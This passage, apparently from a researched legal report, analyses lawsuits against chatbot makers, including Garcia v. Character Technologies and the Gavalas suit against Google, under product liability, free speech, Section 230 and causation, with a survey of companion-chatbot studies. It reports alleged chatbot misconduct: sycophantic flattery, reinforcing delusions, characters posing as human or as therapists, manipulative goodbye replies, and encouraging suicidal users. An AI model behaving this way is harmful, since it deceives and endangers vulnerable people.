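Kuhl also stressed that the alleged dangers of social media were "features", not "bugs", so there was no need for strict liability, a doctrine designed for unanticipated defects. The flattery in GPT-4o's April 2025 update, which OpenAI seems to have produced by accident, looks more like a bug. Strict liability would suit that kind of failure better than it suited the conduct Kaley complained of.

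Other judges have disagreed with Kuhl about social media platforms. Later in 2023, the federal court handling the parallel social media cases let some product claims go forward in its *Order granting and denying in part* (2023). The court compared alleged defects in particular functions with defects in physical goods, rather than asking whether a whole platform is a product.

The disagreement matters to the many chatbot plaintiffs who plead strict product liability. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* favours extending product law to social media, and argues that the verdict could become a "Big Tobacco" moment only if courts are willing to do so. Congress could also settle the question for chatbots. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley have introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability law to AI systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New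 Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*.

### What the Garcia ruling decided

The fullest judicial discussion of these questions in a companion chatbot case is the 21 May 2025 order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida was ruling on motions to dismiss, so she had to assume that Megan Garcia's allegations about her son's death were true.

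Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, argued that its app was a service, not a product. Florida's Supreme Court has not defined "product" in a way that settles whether software counts as one. Conway looked at earlier cases, including one in which a Florida trial judge treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a product because the claim arose from the app itself and not from any idea expressed in it.

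She then divided Garcia's allegations into content and design. The content allegations concerned the sexual nature of some conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide. The design allegations concerned the lack of age checks and reporting tools, users' inability to exclude indecent content, and the programming of characters to use human mannerisms. She held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the "ideas or expressions within the app".

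Conway treated the characters' human mannerisms as design rather than content. According to Garcia, the characters stuttered to convey nervousness and typed sounds such as "Uhm", and the app showed moving dots as though someone were typing. The dots are much like a notification, but the stutter is made of words.

Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". This is persuasive for age checks, because a company that keeps a 14-year-old out prevents every conversation he would have had. It is less persuasive for a persona because, as R Street Institute pointed out, almost everything an AI system does reflects some design decision.

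Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, just as the US Supreme Court had once let a beer seller defend the rights of its customers. But the company still had to show that the text its chatbot generated, using a large language model (LLM), was speech. It compared its characters to those in video games, and conversations with them to conversations on social media, both of which courts have protected. Conway replied that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech".

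Conway relied on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform lets an AI system decide what to remove. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked similar, and concluded that she was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech "at this stage".

Some accounts make the ruling sound broader than it was. Conway left open whether the chatbot's outputs are protected speech, but the Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, summarised her ruling as meaning that they are not, because no human intention lies behind them. The title of Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* could also mislead, although the firm quotes the limit Conway placed on her product ruling.

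Conway dismissed only one of Garcia's claims outright, intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida law usually requires offensive physical contact for such a claim, and the alleged conduct was aimed at Sewell, not his mother. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also left the case because Garcia no longer wanted to sue it. Google remained a defendant, accused of knowingly helping to build a dangerous product. The two founders also remained, though Conway let them renew their objection that a Florida court had no power over them.

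The negligence claim, the closest to Kaley's, was among those that survived. Conway held that the defendants owed a duty of care because they had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control that risk. That part of her reasoning did not require the app to be a product.

### Why the settlement left both points open

A ruling on a motion to dismiss decides only whether a case may continue. Character Technologies could have raised its speech defence again with evidence about how the model produces its replies. A jury would have had to decide whether the alleged defects existed and whether they harmed Sewell. The parties settled in January 2026, before either happened.

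The company also could not simply appeal. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech organisation FIRE, explains that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to an immediate appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. FIRE filed a brief supporting an early appeal in June 2025, but the parties settled before any appeals court had reviewed the ruling.

### Google's argument about changing outputs

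Google argued against product liability in a suit over the death of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man. His father, Joel, alleges that Gemini drew him into delusions and sent him on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami International Airport (Fortune, 2026). Jonathan later killed himself. The family says that Gemini's tone changed after he began using its voice feature, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*.

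In a motion filed on 15 May 2026, Google argued that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not suitable targets for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). The argument has something in common with Kuhl's. If a car has badly designed brakes, every car of that model has them, and an engineer can examine one to learn about the rest. But two people who ask Gemini the same question may get different answers, and each answer also depends on what the person wrote earlier. A defect may never appear again in the same form, which makes it hard to inspect.

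A chatbot's replies vary, but the model that produces them does not change with each reply, so repeated testing can reveal its tendencies. De Freitas and colleagues tested companion apps in roughly this way by repeatedly saying goodbye to them. A plaintiff could present an app's rate of manipulative replies as a property of the product.

Google's argument is therefore strongest against a claim about a single strange reply, and weaker against a claim that the system tends to flatter people or go along with delusions. The Gavalas family's claim about a change after the switch to voice would be of the second kind if tests of the voice feature confirmed that change.

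### The free speech defence

Chatbot companies can also point to decades of failed lawsuits over books, songs and games. Character Technologies cited suits that blamed suicides on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and on the game Dungeons & Dragons, according to Courthouse News. "The medium makes no difference," its lawyer wrote. Conway also cited cases in which courts refused to treat the ideas in video games and in Dungeons & Dragons as products, even when a plaintiff blamed them for a killing.

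These precedents protect works even when they may have influenced someone. A novelist who romanticises death is not liable when a reader dies, and most people would not want courts to make novelists more cautious. If a chatbot's story about death counts as the same kind of expression, it is not obvious why the company should be liable.

Unlike a song, which is the same for every listener, a chatbot responds to what one user has written, sometimes just after that user has mentioned suicide. In the 1988 song case, the court said the plaintiff would have had to show that the music was "directed and intended" to bring about listeners' imminent suicide. A chatbot's reply is directed at a particular user in a way that the song was not, but it would be very hard to show that anyone at the company intended the user to die.

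California plaintiffs have a more helpful precedent from 1975. A radio station ran a prize contest that sent listeners racing through city streets, and someone died in a crash. The state's Supreme Court held the station liable because the First Amendment does not excuse physical injury merely because the defendant caused it with words. Kuhl relied on that decision in 2023. It fits chatbots fairly well, since the station, like a chatbot company, created a foreseeable danger by encouraging people to act.

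The companies' other main argument concerns their users' rights. Character Technologies said that a win for Garcia would violate other people's right to talk to its characters, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, which notes that Garcia had asked for both money and a court order that would fundamentally change the app. The argument is strongest for adults who know that they are talking to a machine and value it. A rule that made every companion chatbot cold would take away something they value, whatever its effect on teenagers.

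In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), FIRE added that developers have speech rights of their own. It argued that people make "indisputably expressive decisions" when they code, train and fine-tune a model to produce the outputs they want. It accused Conway of assuming that the output was not expressive before examining the question.

AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech* (2025) also criticised Conway for doubting that a chatbot's words are speech. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, was less sure what the defendants were claiming, since the company relied on its users' rights without saying whether it was itself the publisher of the words. He also thought Conway was visibly uncomfortable with the speech question and had used "at this stage" to put it off.

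Critics had attacked Kuhl on similar grounds. Techdirt called her 2023 decision to let the negligence claim proceed ridiculous and hoped a higher court would correct her on the First Amendment. The appeal from Kaley's verdict may give a higher court that chance. If the Court of Appeal accepted YouTube's argument that features such as notifications are expression, chatbot plaintiffs in California would find it very hard to challenge a chatbot's tone, which is much closer to expression than a notification is.

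### How the plaintiffs answer

In their June 2026 reply to Google, the Gavalas family's lawyers argued that Gemini's outputs "are not speech at all" and that the First Amendment gives nobody a right to sell a dangerous product just because it mimics human language, according to MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026). In October, the widow of a man killed in the Florida State University shooting also told a federal court that free speech does not shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

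Garcia's lawyers argued that even if the chatbot's output was speech, the court should apply intermediate scrutiny, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. Courts commonly use this test for rules that affect speech without targeting its message, and it is easier to satisfy than the strict scrutiny that Lyons thinks should apply. The test suits a demand for age checks, but it is a poor fit for a demand that the chatbot be less affectionate, because a judge would have to look at what the chatbot says to know whether the company had complied.

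Intent is also a problem for both sides. Evidence that a company deliberately made its chatbot loving helps plaintiffs prove fault and win punitive damages, but it also makes the persona look more like the expressive choice that FIRE describes. If the affection emerged from training without anyone choosing it, the company has a weaker claim to be expressing itself, but the plaintiff has less evidence that the company meant to make anyone dependent.

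Plaintiffs can avoid the worst of this problem by claiming negligence, arguing that the company carelessly failed to notice or correct what training had produced. If the company says a reply was an accident, it can hardly also say that the reply was its message. But it could still invoke its users' right to receive the output, which does not depend on what the company intended.

### How each kind of allegation fares

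Plaintiffs' strongest claims are about missing age checks, session limits and alerts to parents. Conway treated missing age checks as a design issue, and Kuhl let plaintiffs pursue a similar claim that platforms had made it easy for children to hide their use from their parents. A company can add these safeguards without changing what the chatbot says, but most of them protect children. Jonathan Gavalas was 36, so he would have passed any age check, and companies don't normally offer parental alerts for adults.

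Courts could treat complaints about a chatbot's persona, affection and flattery as objections to its design or to its speech. Conway's treatment of human mannerisms favours the plaintiffs, but she had not decided whether the output was speech. Evidence that a chatbot behaves the same way across thousands of conversations would help show that the problem lies in its design. It would not settle the question, because a newspaper's political slant also shows up across thousands of articles, and the First Amendment protects it.

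Plaintiffs have a better chance when the persona deceives people. Garcia alleged that characters insisted they were human and that some posed as licensed therapists. Conway let Garcia's claim under Florida's deceptive trade practices law proceed on the basis that Sewell had believed the characters were real. That argument is of little use to someone who always knew they were talking to software and became attached anyway.

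Product claims are weakest when they target particular statements, because courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products. One exception came in 1985, when a California appeals court allowed strict liability for a printed navigation chart that left out the highest ground near an airport. The parents who say that ChatGPT gave their daughter a dangerous schedule for reducing her epilepsy medication might compare the schedule to that chart. Kuhl pointed out, however, that every pilot who bought the chart got the same error. A chatbot may give a dangerous schedule to only one person.

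A chatbot's statement can also be hard to separate from the design behind it. In the last conversation that Garcia's complaint quotes, a character asked Sewell to "come home". The words are harmless on their own, and a filter that looked only for talk of suicide might have missed them. Their alleged danger came from the months of simulated attachment before them, so to assess them, a court would have to consider how the company had built the character.

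Plaintiffs can also sue under laws that deal directly with speech. In July 2026 a judge ordered Google to defend a defamation suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). A company may have to answer in court for what its system writes, whether or not the system counts as a product. But defamation concerns damage to reputation, which is not the harm Sewell or Gavalas suffered.

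The 13-year-old's lawyers are suing Google under California's Companion Chatbot Law, which took effect in 2026, as well as for defective design and negligence. Bloomberg Government reported in 2025 that the state's new rules require chatbot operators to have a protocol for preventing suicidal content and to limit the sexually explicit content that minors see. A claim under the statute does not require a court to decide that Gemini is a product. Google could still raise a First Amendment defense, because those rules concern what a chatbot says.

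## Does Section 230 protect chatbot makers as it protects platforms?

Section 230 probably protects a chatbot maker much less than it protects Instagram, because it covers only information that somebody else provided, and a chatbot's replies come from the company's own system. It could still apply when a chatbot passes on other people's words. As of early December 2026, there were no reports of a court ruling on either situation.

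### The three parts of the test

Under the test that federal courts in California use, Section 230 defeats a claim only if:

1. the company provides an interactive computer service, such as a website or an app;
2. the claim treats the company as the publisher or speaker of some information; and
3. somebody else provided that information.

For the second part, judges look at what the plaintiff says the company should have done. If the company could have done that only by checking, removing or reordering other people's posts, the claim treats the company as a publisher.

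For the third part, a company counts as a provider if it was responsible even "in part" for creating or developing the information. The Ninth Circuit asks whether the company made a "material contribution" to what makes the content unlawful. In a 2008 case, the housing site Roommates.com had required users to answer questions about matters such as family status, allegedly in breach of fair housing law. Section 230 did not protect the site for those questions, because it had written them, but did protect it for a blank box where users could add their own comments.

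### Two judges, two answers on infinite scroll

Instagram and YouTube clearly meet the first part of the test, and other people made most of what Kaley saw there. The dispute in her case was over the second part.

In *P.F., et al. v. Meta Platforms, Inc., et al* (2025), Judge Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court explained why Kaley's case could go to a jury. Meta had argued that infinite scroll merely led Kaley to watch other people's content. Kuhl replied that a feature can itself cause harm, even if it does so by keeping someone watching content that is also harmful. Kaley had testified that infinite scroll harmed her and that YouTube's autoplay contributed to her addiction. Kuhl let the jury decide whether the features or the content had made her ill.

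The jury instructions followed the same approach. According to Calvert, jurors could not hold a company liable for allowing other people's content on its platform or for recommending that content to Kaley. They could hold it liable only for harm from a feature or activity that was part of the platform's design or operation.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the parallel federal cases, applied a different test. In her November 2023 order (Northern District of California, 2023), she considered each alleged defect separately and asked whether the companies could fix it without changing how they published other people's content.

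| Alleged defect | Can the claim proceed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weak age checks and parental controls | Yes | A company could alert parents without changing any post |
| No tools for users to limit their own time | Yes | The user chooses to see less |
| Beauty filters | Yes | Seeing the altered picture can harm a child even if nobody posts it |
| Notifications of the company's own content, such as Snapchat awards | Yes | Nobody else provided the content |
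| Notifications of other people's posts, comments or likes | No | They alert users to other people's content |
| No default limit on the length of a session | No | The company would have to publish less |
| Endless feeds and autoplay | No | The company would have to publish less |
| Algorithms that promote addictive engagement | No | Choosing which posts to show, and to whom, is publishing |

Endless feeds and autoplay were central to Kaley's case, so a federal jury would have heard a much narrower version of it.

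A case can still be expensive for a platform after Section 230 narrows it. According to the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), by June 2026 Section 230 had limited the states' harmful-design claims against Meta to three kinds of feature: appearance-altering tools, features for restricting time on the platform, and Instagram's option of having several accounts. Meta still settled for $17 billion two months later, though the states were also suing over deception and children's privacy.

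### Why the appeal may turn on this

Meta expects the appeals court to overturn Kuhl's ruling, a spokesperson told Insurance Journal (2026). Goldman wrote in *Court Dismisses School Districts’ Lawsuits Over Social Media “Addiction”* (2024) that he "vigorously" disagreed with the 2023 rulings by both Kuhl and the federal judge, because even the federal ruling let some claims proceed. He says in Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?* that the industry faces "existential legal liability" unless it wins broad relief on appeal.

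Meta's best recent precedent is the Ninth Circuit's *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026). Two Rohingya women alleged that Facebook's algorithm had promoted hateful posts in Myanmar because such posts kept people engaged, and that likes and comments had encouraged users to write more of them. They called this defective product design. The court held in April that promoting posts is publishing, whatever the plaintiff calls it. It also held that Facebook had not materially contributed to the posts, because its algorithm treated hateful content like any other content.

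Kaley's lawyers can answer that the Rohingya were harmed by what the posts said, whereas autoplay can keep a child watching regardless of what the next video shows. The Ninth Circuit distinguished the earlier case about Snapchat's speed filter, in which the danger did not depend on anyone's post. Kaley's complaint about likes is more vulnerable, because the court attributed similar "social rewards" to the users who gave them.

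Two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2025 also show that Section 230 protection depends heavily on how a plaintiff describes the company's duty. The court rejected a boy's claim that the dating app Grindr should not have matched him with adults who would abuse him, because that duty would have required Grindr to monitor what users posted. But it held that Section 230 did not bar a claim about Twitter's tools for reporting harmful content, even if better tools might lead Twitter to monitor more posts.

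All three judges in the Rohingya case thought their court's precedents had stretched Section 230 too far. Two would have let the claims proceed if those precedents had not bound them. The third, Ryan Nelson, would withhold protection from "modern" personalised algorithms, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide*. The women asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request in June, as Curley (2026) reported in *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*.

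California's appeals courts do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit, even on federal law. At least one other state judge has taken Kuhl's view. In February, Judge Beth McGowen tentatively refused to dismiss California's suit over TikTok's algorithms, according to Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026).

If the Court of Appeal preferred Gonzalez Rogers's list, it might order a new trial of Kaley's case. The jurors had to decide whether each company had been negligent in designing or operating its platform, but not which feature was to blame. Before the trial, Meta had requested separate rulings on 20 injuries, features and warnings, but Kuhl refused because California procedure did not let her decide only part of a claim. As a result, nobody can tell whether the jurors relied on Instagram's beauty filters, which Gonzalez Rogers would allow as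 grounds for a claim, or on infinite scroll, which she would not.

The jury's separate finding on warnings may be safer. In an earlier case, a modelling website allegedly knew that rapists were using it to find victims. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not excuse the site's failure to warn users, because it could have warned them without removing any post. But Gonzalez Rogers has expressed "skepticism" about the warning claims against Meta and allowed them only "for now", according to the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026).

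### When the chatbot writes the words

ChatGPT and Character.AI are interactive computer services, so they meet the first part of the test. A claim about what a chatbot told someone may also treat the company as a speaker, which would meet the second part. But the defence probably fails on the third, because nobody outside the company provided the reply. Cogburn thought chatbot makers were more exposed to liability than platforms for this reason. The Ninth Circuit repeated in its August ruling that companies can still be liable for "the creation of content".

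Chatbot plaintiffs could therefore make some of the claims that Gonzalez Rogers barred in the social media cases. She rejected the claim about session limits because such limits would have required the platforms to publish less of other people's content. A chatbot that stopped after an hour would withhold only the company's own text. A companion's message asking the user to come back is more like one of Snapchat's awards than like an alert about a friend's post. A company that trains a model on what users like is shaping its own replies rather than choosing among other people's posts.

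At least one lawyer, Hayden Miller, still considers Section 230 a significant hurdle for plaintiffs. The companies' best argument would be that a chatbot's model is a neutral tool, like the blank boxes in which people write Facebook posts, and that it responds to whatever users type. They could add that the model learned to write from other people's text.

But a blank box only displays what a user typed. Someone who types "I feel alone tonight" has not provided the chatbot's reply, "I'm the only one who understands you". Neither have the people whose writing went into the training data, unless the model copied the sentence from one of them.

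The companies' free speech defence could also weaken their claim to Section 230 protection. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that TikTok's video recommendations were the company's own expression, and that Section 230 therefore did not protect them. The Ninth Circuit has not accepted this reasoning for feeds. But a chatbot maker that calls the replies its own expression can hardly claim that somebody else provided them, as Section 230 requires. It would be safer to rely on its users' right to receive the replies, as Character Technologies did in Garcia's case.

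### Characters, summaries and social networks

The Section 230 defence is stronger when a chatbot's reply includes other people's material. Courts would have to decide who contributed the part that caused the harm.

Suppose a Character.AI user creates a jealous boyfriend and writes sample lines in which he threatens to hurt himself if his partner leaves. Section 230 probably protects the company for displaying that description, just as it protects a site that hosts a story. If the character repeats one of the sample lines, the company can say that the creator provided it. But most of a character's replies are sentences the creator never wrote. For those, the company could argue that the creator supplied the jealousy and that the model treats every character the same way, much as Facebook's algorithm treated every post. This may be the best Section 230 argument any companion company has. It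 would fail if the company had trained its characters to cling to users regardless of what their creators wrote, because the clinging would then be the company's own contribution.

A chatbot that only quotes a web page is in much the same position as a search engine, because an exact quotation is somebody else's information. Summaries are harder to classify. If a health website gives a dangerous dose and the chatbot repeats it accurately, the danger came from the website, but if the chatbot changes two tablets to twelve, it came from the chatbot. A company might point out that Section 230's definitions cover software that can "digest" content. Gonzalez Rogers rejected a similar argument from the social media companies, explaining in her Northern District of California order that the definition determines which companies can use the defence but does not protect their own content.

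**A chatbot inside a social network.** A company can be both a host and an author on the same page, so courts look at the statement in dispute. A news site can be liable for its own article while Section 230 protects it for the readers' comments underneath. Similarly, Section 230 could protect Meta for a teenager's post on Instagram but not for its chatbot's reply to that teenager. The answer is less clear if the chatbot recommends another user's post. Under the Rohingya decision, the recommendation is publishing, but a sentence it adds, such as "this diet will make you happy", would still be the chatbot's own.

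The distinction already matters to xAI, whose chatbot Grok posts on the social network X. The Tech Justice Law Project's *January 2026 Tech Litigation Roundup & Analysis* (2026) reports that Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, has sued as part of the backlash against Grok for generating and posting sexualised images of real women. X would have a much better claim to Section 230 protection for such an image if a user had uploaded it than if Grok had made it, even at a user's request.

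### Have courts "rejected" the defence for chatbots?

The known rulings do not support Stan's claim, in her June article on AI's possible "Big Tobacco moment", that courts "have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots".

Conway's May 2025 ruling in Garcia's case did not decide whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's replies. Character Technologies' motion relied on the First Amendment, according to FIRE.

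There are no reports of OpenAI losing on this ground either. Law360's summary of its motion to dismiss the Florida State University shooting case mentions other defences, but not Section 230. In the coordinated San Francisco cases, an early ban on demurrers delayed any ruling on OpenAI's legal defences. OpenAI may not have given up the Section 230 defence, since a company can list it when answering a complaint, long before asking a judge to rule on it.

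Kuhl did reject a Section 230 defence the day after Stan's article appeared, but the defence was Meta's and concerned Instagram, not a chatbot. The same caution applies to a claim that Kaley's lawyer, Matthew Bergman, made in the Social Media Victims Law Center press release. He said Section 230 is "no longer a safe harbor" for companies that deliberately design addictive products. The Rohingya women had lost on Section 230 only six weeks earlier.

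An appellate ruling on whether Section 230 protects chatbot makers could take years. The Ninth Circuit held in August that a company whose Section 230 defence fails early in a federal case has no automatic right to appeal before the final judgment. A chatbot maker that loses this argument before trial could therefore have its internal documents shown to a jury before any higher court considers the defence. The digital rights lawyer Sophia Cope (2026) criticised the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms … to Fight Lengthy and Costly Lawsuits*.

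### If Kaley loses on Section 230

If the Court of Appeal holds that infinite scroll and autoplay are ways of publishing other people's posts, Kaley could lose her award or face a second trial, and thousands of social media plaintiffs in California would have to rely on other features. That reasoning would depend on the posts having come from someone else, so it would not apply to a chatbot that wrote its own replies. The families suing OpenAI in San Francisco could still argue that Section 230 does not cover ChatGPT.

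Chatbot plaintiffs would still be worse off. The only Los Angeles jury award for addictive design would be gone, along with much of the pressure on other companies to settle. Kuhl's distinction between design and content would also carry less weight, and chatbot plaintiffs need a similar distinction to answer the free speech defence. A broad opinion, such as one protecting any tool that responds neutrally to users, could help Character.AI defend against claims about characters that its users wrote.

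A win for Kaley on Section 230 would be of limited help to chatbot plaintiffs. It would confirm that a company can be liable for a feature that delivers other people's content, but most of them are suing over words the company's own system wrote. YouTube's free speech argument on appeal matters more to them, because a company can make that argument about its own system's words too.

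## Can plaintiffs prove that a chatbot caused the harm?

Some plaintiffs probably can, especially if the chat logs show a chatbot encouraging someone who had already told it about suicidal thoughts. Research on chatbot users in general will help them less. Experiments have found that a warmer, more personal chatbot makes people more attached to it, but nobody has shown that companion chatbots raise the rate of suicide or serious mental illness. Kaley's verdict also helps with only part of the proof, because her injury came from years of compulsive use, while most chatbot suits concern a death, a psychotic episode or a crime.

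### General and specific causation

Courts often split causation into two questions. The first is whether a kind of exposure can cause a kind of harm, called general causation, and the second is whether it did so in the plaintiff's case, called specific causation. Decades of research show that smoking can cause lung cancer, but a smoker's lawyers may still have to address the possibility that asbestos at work caused their client's tumour.

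Statistics can show that chatbots cause suicide attempts (general causation) without showing that a chatbot caused a particular plaintiff's attempt (specific causation). Suppose 10 in every 100,000 people who don't use companion chatbots attempt suicide each year, compared with 15 in every 100,000 otherwise similar people who do. The chatbots would then account for five of the 15 attempts, so the chance that a chatbot caused any one of them would be one in three, which falls short of "more likely than not". The chance exceeds one half only if chatbots more than double the rate. Otherwise, a plaintiff needs evidence about their own case, such as what the chatbot wrote to them.

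A University of Minnesota law journal's post, *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), predicts that the negligence and wrongful death claims will depend on causation and the facts of each case.

### How Kaley's lawyers proved cause

The jury heard expert witnesses in psychiatry and adolescent addiction on general causation, according to The Lanier Law Firm's *Jury Hits Meta and YouTube with $3 Million Compensatory Verdict*. Scientific American's *Jury finds Meta and YouTube negligent in landmark social media addiction case* reported that the companies argued their platforms are safe for most young users. That may be true, but it doesn't settle general causation, because a product that is safe for most people can still harm a minority.

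Meta's internal documents also helped. The company's figures on how often 11-year-olds returned to Instagram were evidence that the app could form habits in children, but Kaley needed the experts and her own testimony to show that the habit led to depression.

On specific causation, Meta's lawyer asked the jurors, "If you took Instagram away, would anything be different?" The law firm Barclay Damon thinks this captured the legal problem. The question was fair because in California conduct usually isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. But Kaley only had to show that something would have been different, so Meta could defeat her claim by pointing to her troubled home only if it explained all of the harm.

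The only questions about cause in Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) concern harm to K.G.M., so the jurors never separately decided whether the platforms can cause such harm in general. Another plaintiff therefore cannot cite the verdict as a finding that Instagram causes depression in children, let alone that a chatbot does.

### What the experiments have found

In the best-known trial, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal, non-personal or open-ended topics.

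People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels on these measures. In the March 2025 version of the paper, the researchers also reported some advantages for the voice versions after adjusting for time spent. In a later revision, they found no significant effect from the assigned conditions.

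Plaintiffs will want to cite the link with heavy use, but it is not an experimental result, because the researchers assigned the type of conversation and participants chose how long to talk. Lonely people may simply talk for longer. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial also can't show whether using one makes people lonelier than not using one. The average participant spent about five minutes a day on ChatGPT, and the heaviest user about 28, so the trial contains little evidence about the hours-long conversations in some of the lawsuits.

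*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) came closer to testing a design choice. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted the internal workings of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, to produce five versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks.

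People who used the relationship-seeking versions scored about six points higher on a 100-point scale for sadness when conversations ended. They were also more interested in having an AI companion in future. Moderate warmth produced the most attachment, and the warmest version put some people off. But after a month, the researchers found no difference in emotional or social health between people who used warm versions and those who used cold ones.

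Kirk and colleagues also found that about 23 percent of participants wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that psychologists associate with addiction. The researchers estimated that one extra person would develop this pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, they estimated one extra person for every 11.

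This is the best experimental evidence so far that simulated attachment can make people dependent, because the study assigned the warm chatbot at random. But it falls far short of showing injuries like Kaley's. The pattern is a statistical category, not a diagnosis, and the study compared the warm chatbot with a cold one rather than with no chatbot.

Companies can point to a smaller trial summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). For 21 days, 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

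Trials of this size cannot rule out rare but severe harms. If a chatbot caused a suicidal crisis in one of every 10,000 users, a trial of 2,000 people would most likely include no such cases. Researchers also monitor their volunteers and can step in, whereas the families in these lawsuits say nobody intervened.

### Longer use, and evidence of benefit

The longest study of companion users is also the most relevant to compulsive use. For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 adult Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who remained heavily engaged with the chatbots had lower well-being at the second survey, even after the researchers accounted for their well-being at the first. They also spent less time with other people in person, which seemed to explain most of the link.

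The effect was small. Someone whose use was one standard deviation above average at the start would score only about 0.03 standard deviations lower on well-being a year later because of continued heavy use. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because the researchers measured continued use, time with other people and final well-being in the same survey. People might have turned to Character.AI because they had lost touch with friends. Nearly 63 percent of the original group dropped out, and heavier users were less likely to return, so the study may have missed some of the people most affected.

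Other research has found benefits. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-week trial that randomly assigned 486 US students to either the Flourish app or a waiting list. Loneliness fell in both groups but faster among those with the app, who also reported more positive moods. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly. Flourish encourages users to do things with other people, so these results are of little use to a court in judging a chatbot that plays a jealous boyfriend.

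Two of the researchers work for Flourish's maker, and Julian De Freitas advises the company and owns shares in it. De Freitas also led the study of how apps respond to goodbyes, in which Flourish was the only app with no manipulative replies. Defence lawyers could raise his ties to the company if a plaintiff offered that result as proof that a safer companion is possible.

The benefits vary across users. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three trials with 190 participants and found no significant effect on loneliness. Even if the average benefit were large, chatbots could still seriously harm a few people, just as a medicine that helps most patients can kill someone who is allergic to it.

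### Suicide and psychosis

Most research on chatbots and suicide tests what chatbots write, not what happens to the people who read it. In *Scientific Reports*, Pichowicz and colleagues described testing 29 chatbots, including general assistants and mental health apps, with messages from a fictional person at increasing risk of suicide. None responded adequately. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reports that about 52 percent gave marginal responses and 48 percent gave inadequate ones. These results are useful evidence of carelessness, but they can't show that a poor response leads to a death, because no real person was at risk. The same review covers a survey in which some users credited the companion app Replika with easing their suicidal thoughts.

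*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) found no research that had followed young people over time to see how chatbots affect their risk of suicide. Most of the studies it reviewed relied on a single scripted message, whereas teenagers often hint at their distress over a long conversation. Companion apps tended to do worse than general assistants when researchers posed as adolescents in crisis. The reviewers work for Crisis Text Line, which offers people in crisis human support by text, but the lack of long-term research doesn't depend on whether that service is better than a chatbot.

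The nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 chatbot conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). The latest models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide or reinforce delusions, but they still often complied with requests for farewell notes when the user's distress should have been obvious. A plaintiff harmed by an older model could use such tests to argue that a safer reply was technically possible, although California's rules of evidence limit the use of later improvements to prove negligence.

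The evidence on psychosis is even weaker. Doctors have described patients whose delusions began or grew worse during heavy chatbot use, but *The Parallel Consultation*, a review from August 2026, concludes that such reports cannot show that the chatbot was responsible. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* urges similar caution about press reports, which often rely on what a family or journalist believed.

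A single case report can still be useful in court. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians saw the chatbot as one of several factors in the patient's deterioration, though not as the primary cause of the psychosis. That could be enough to establish causation under California's substantial factor test.

### How this compares with social media research

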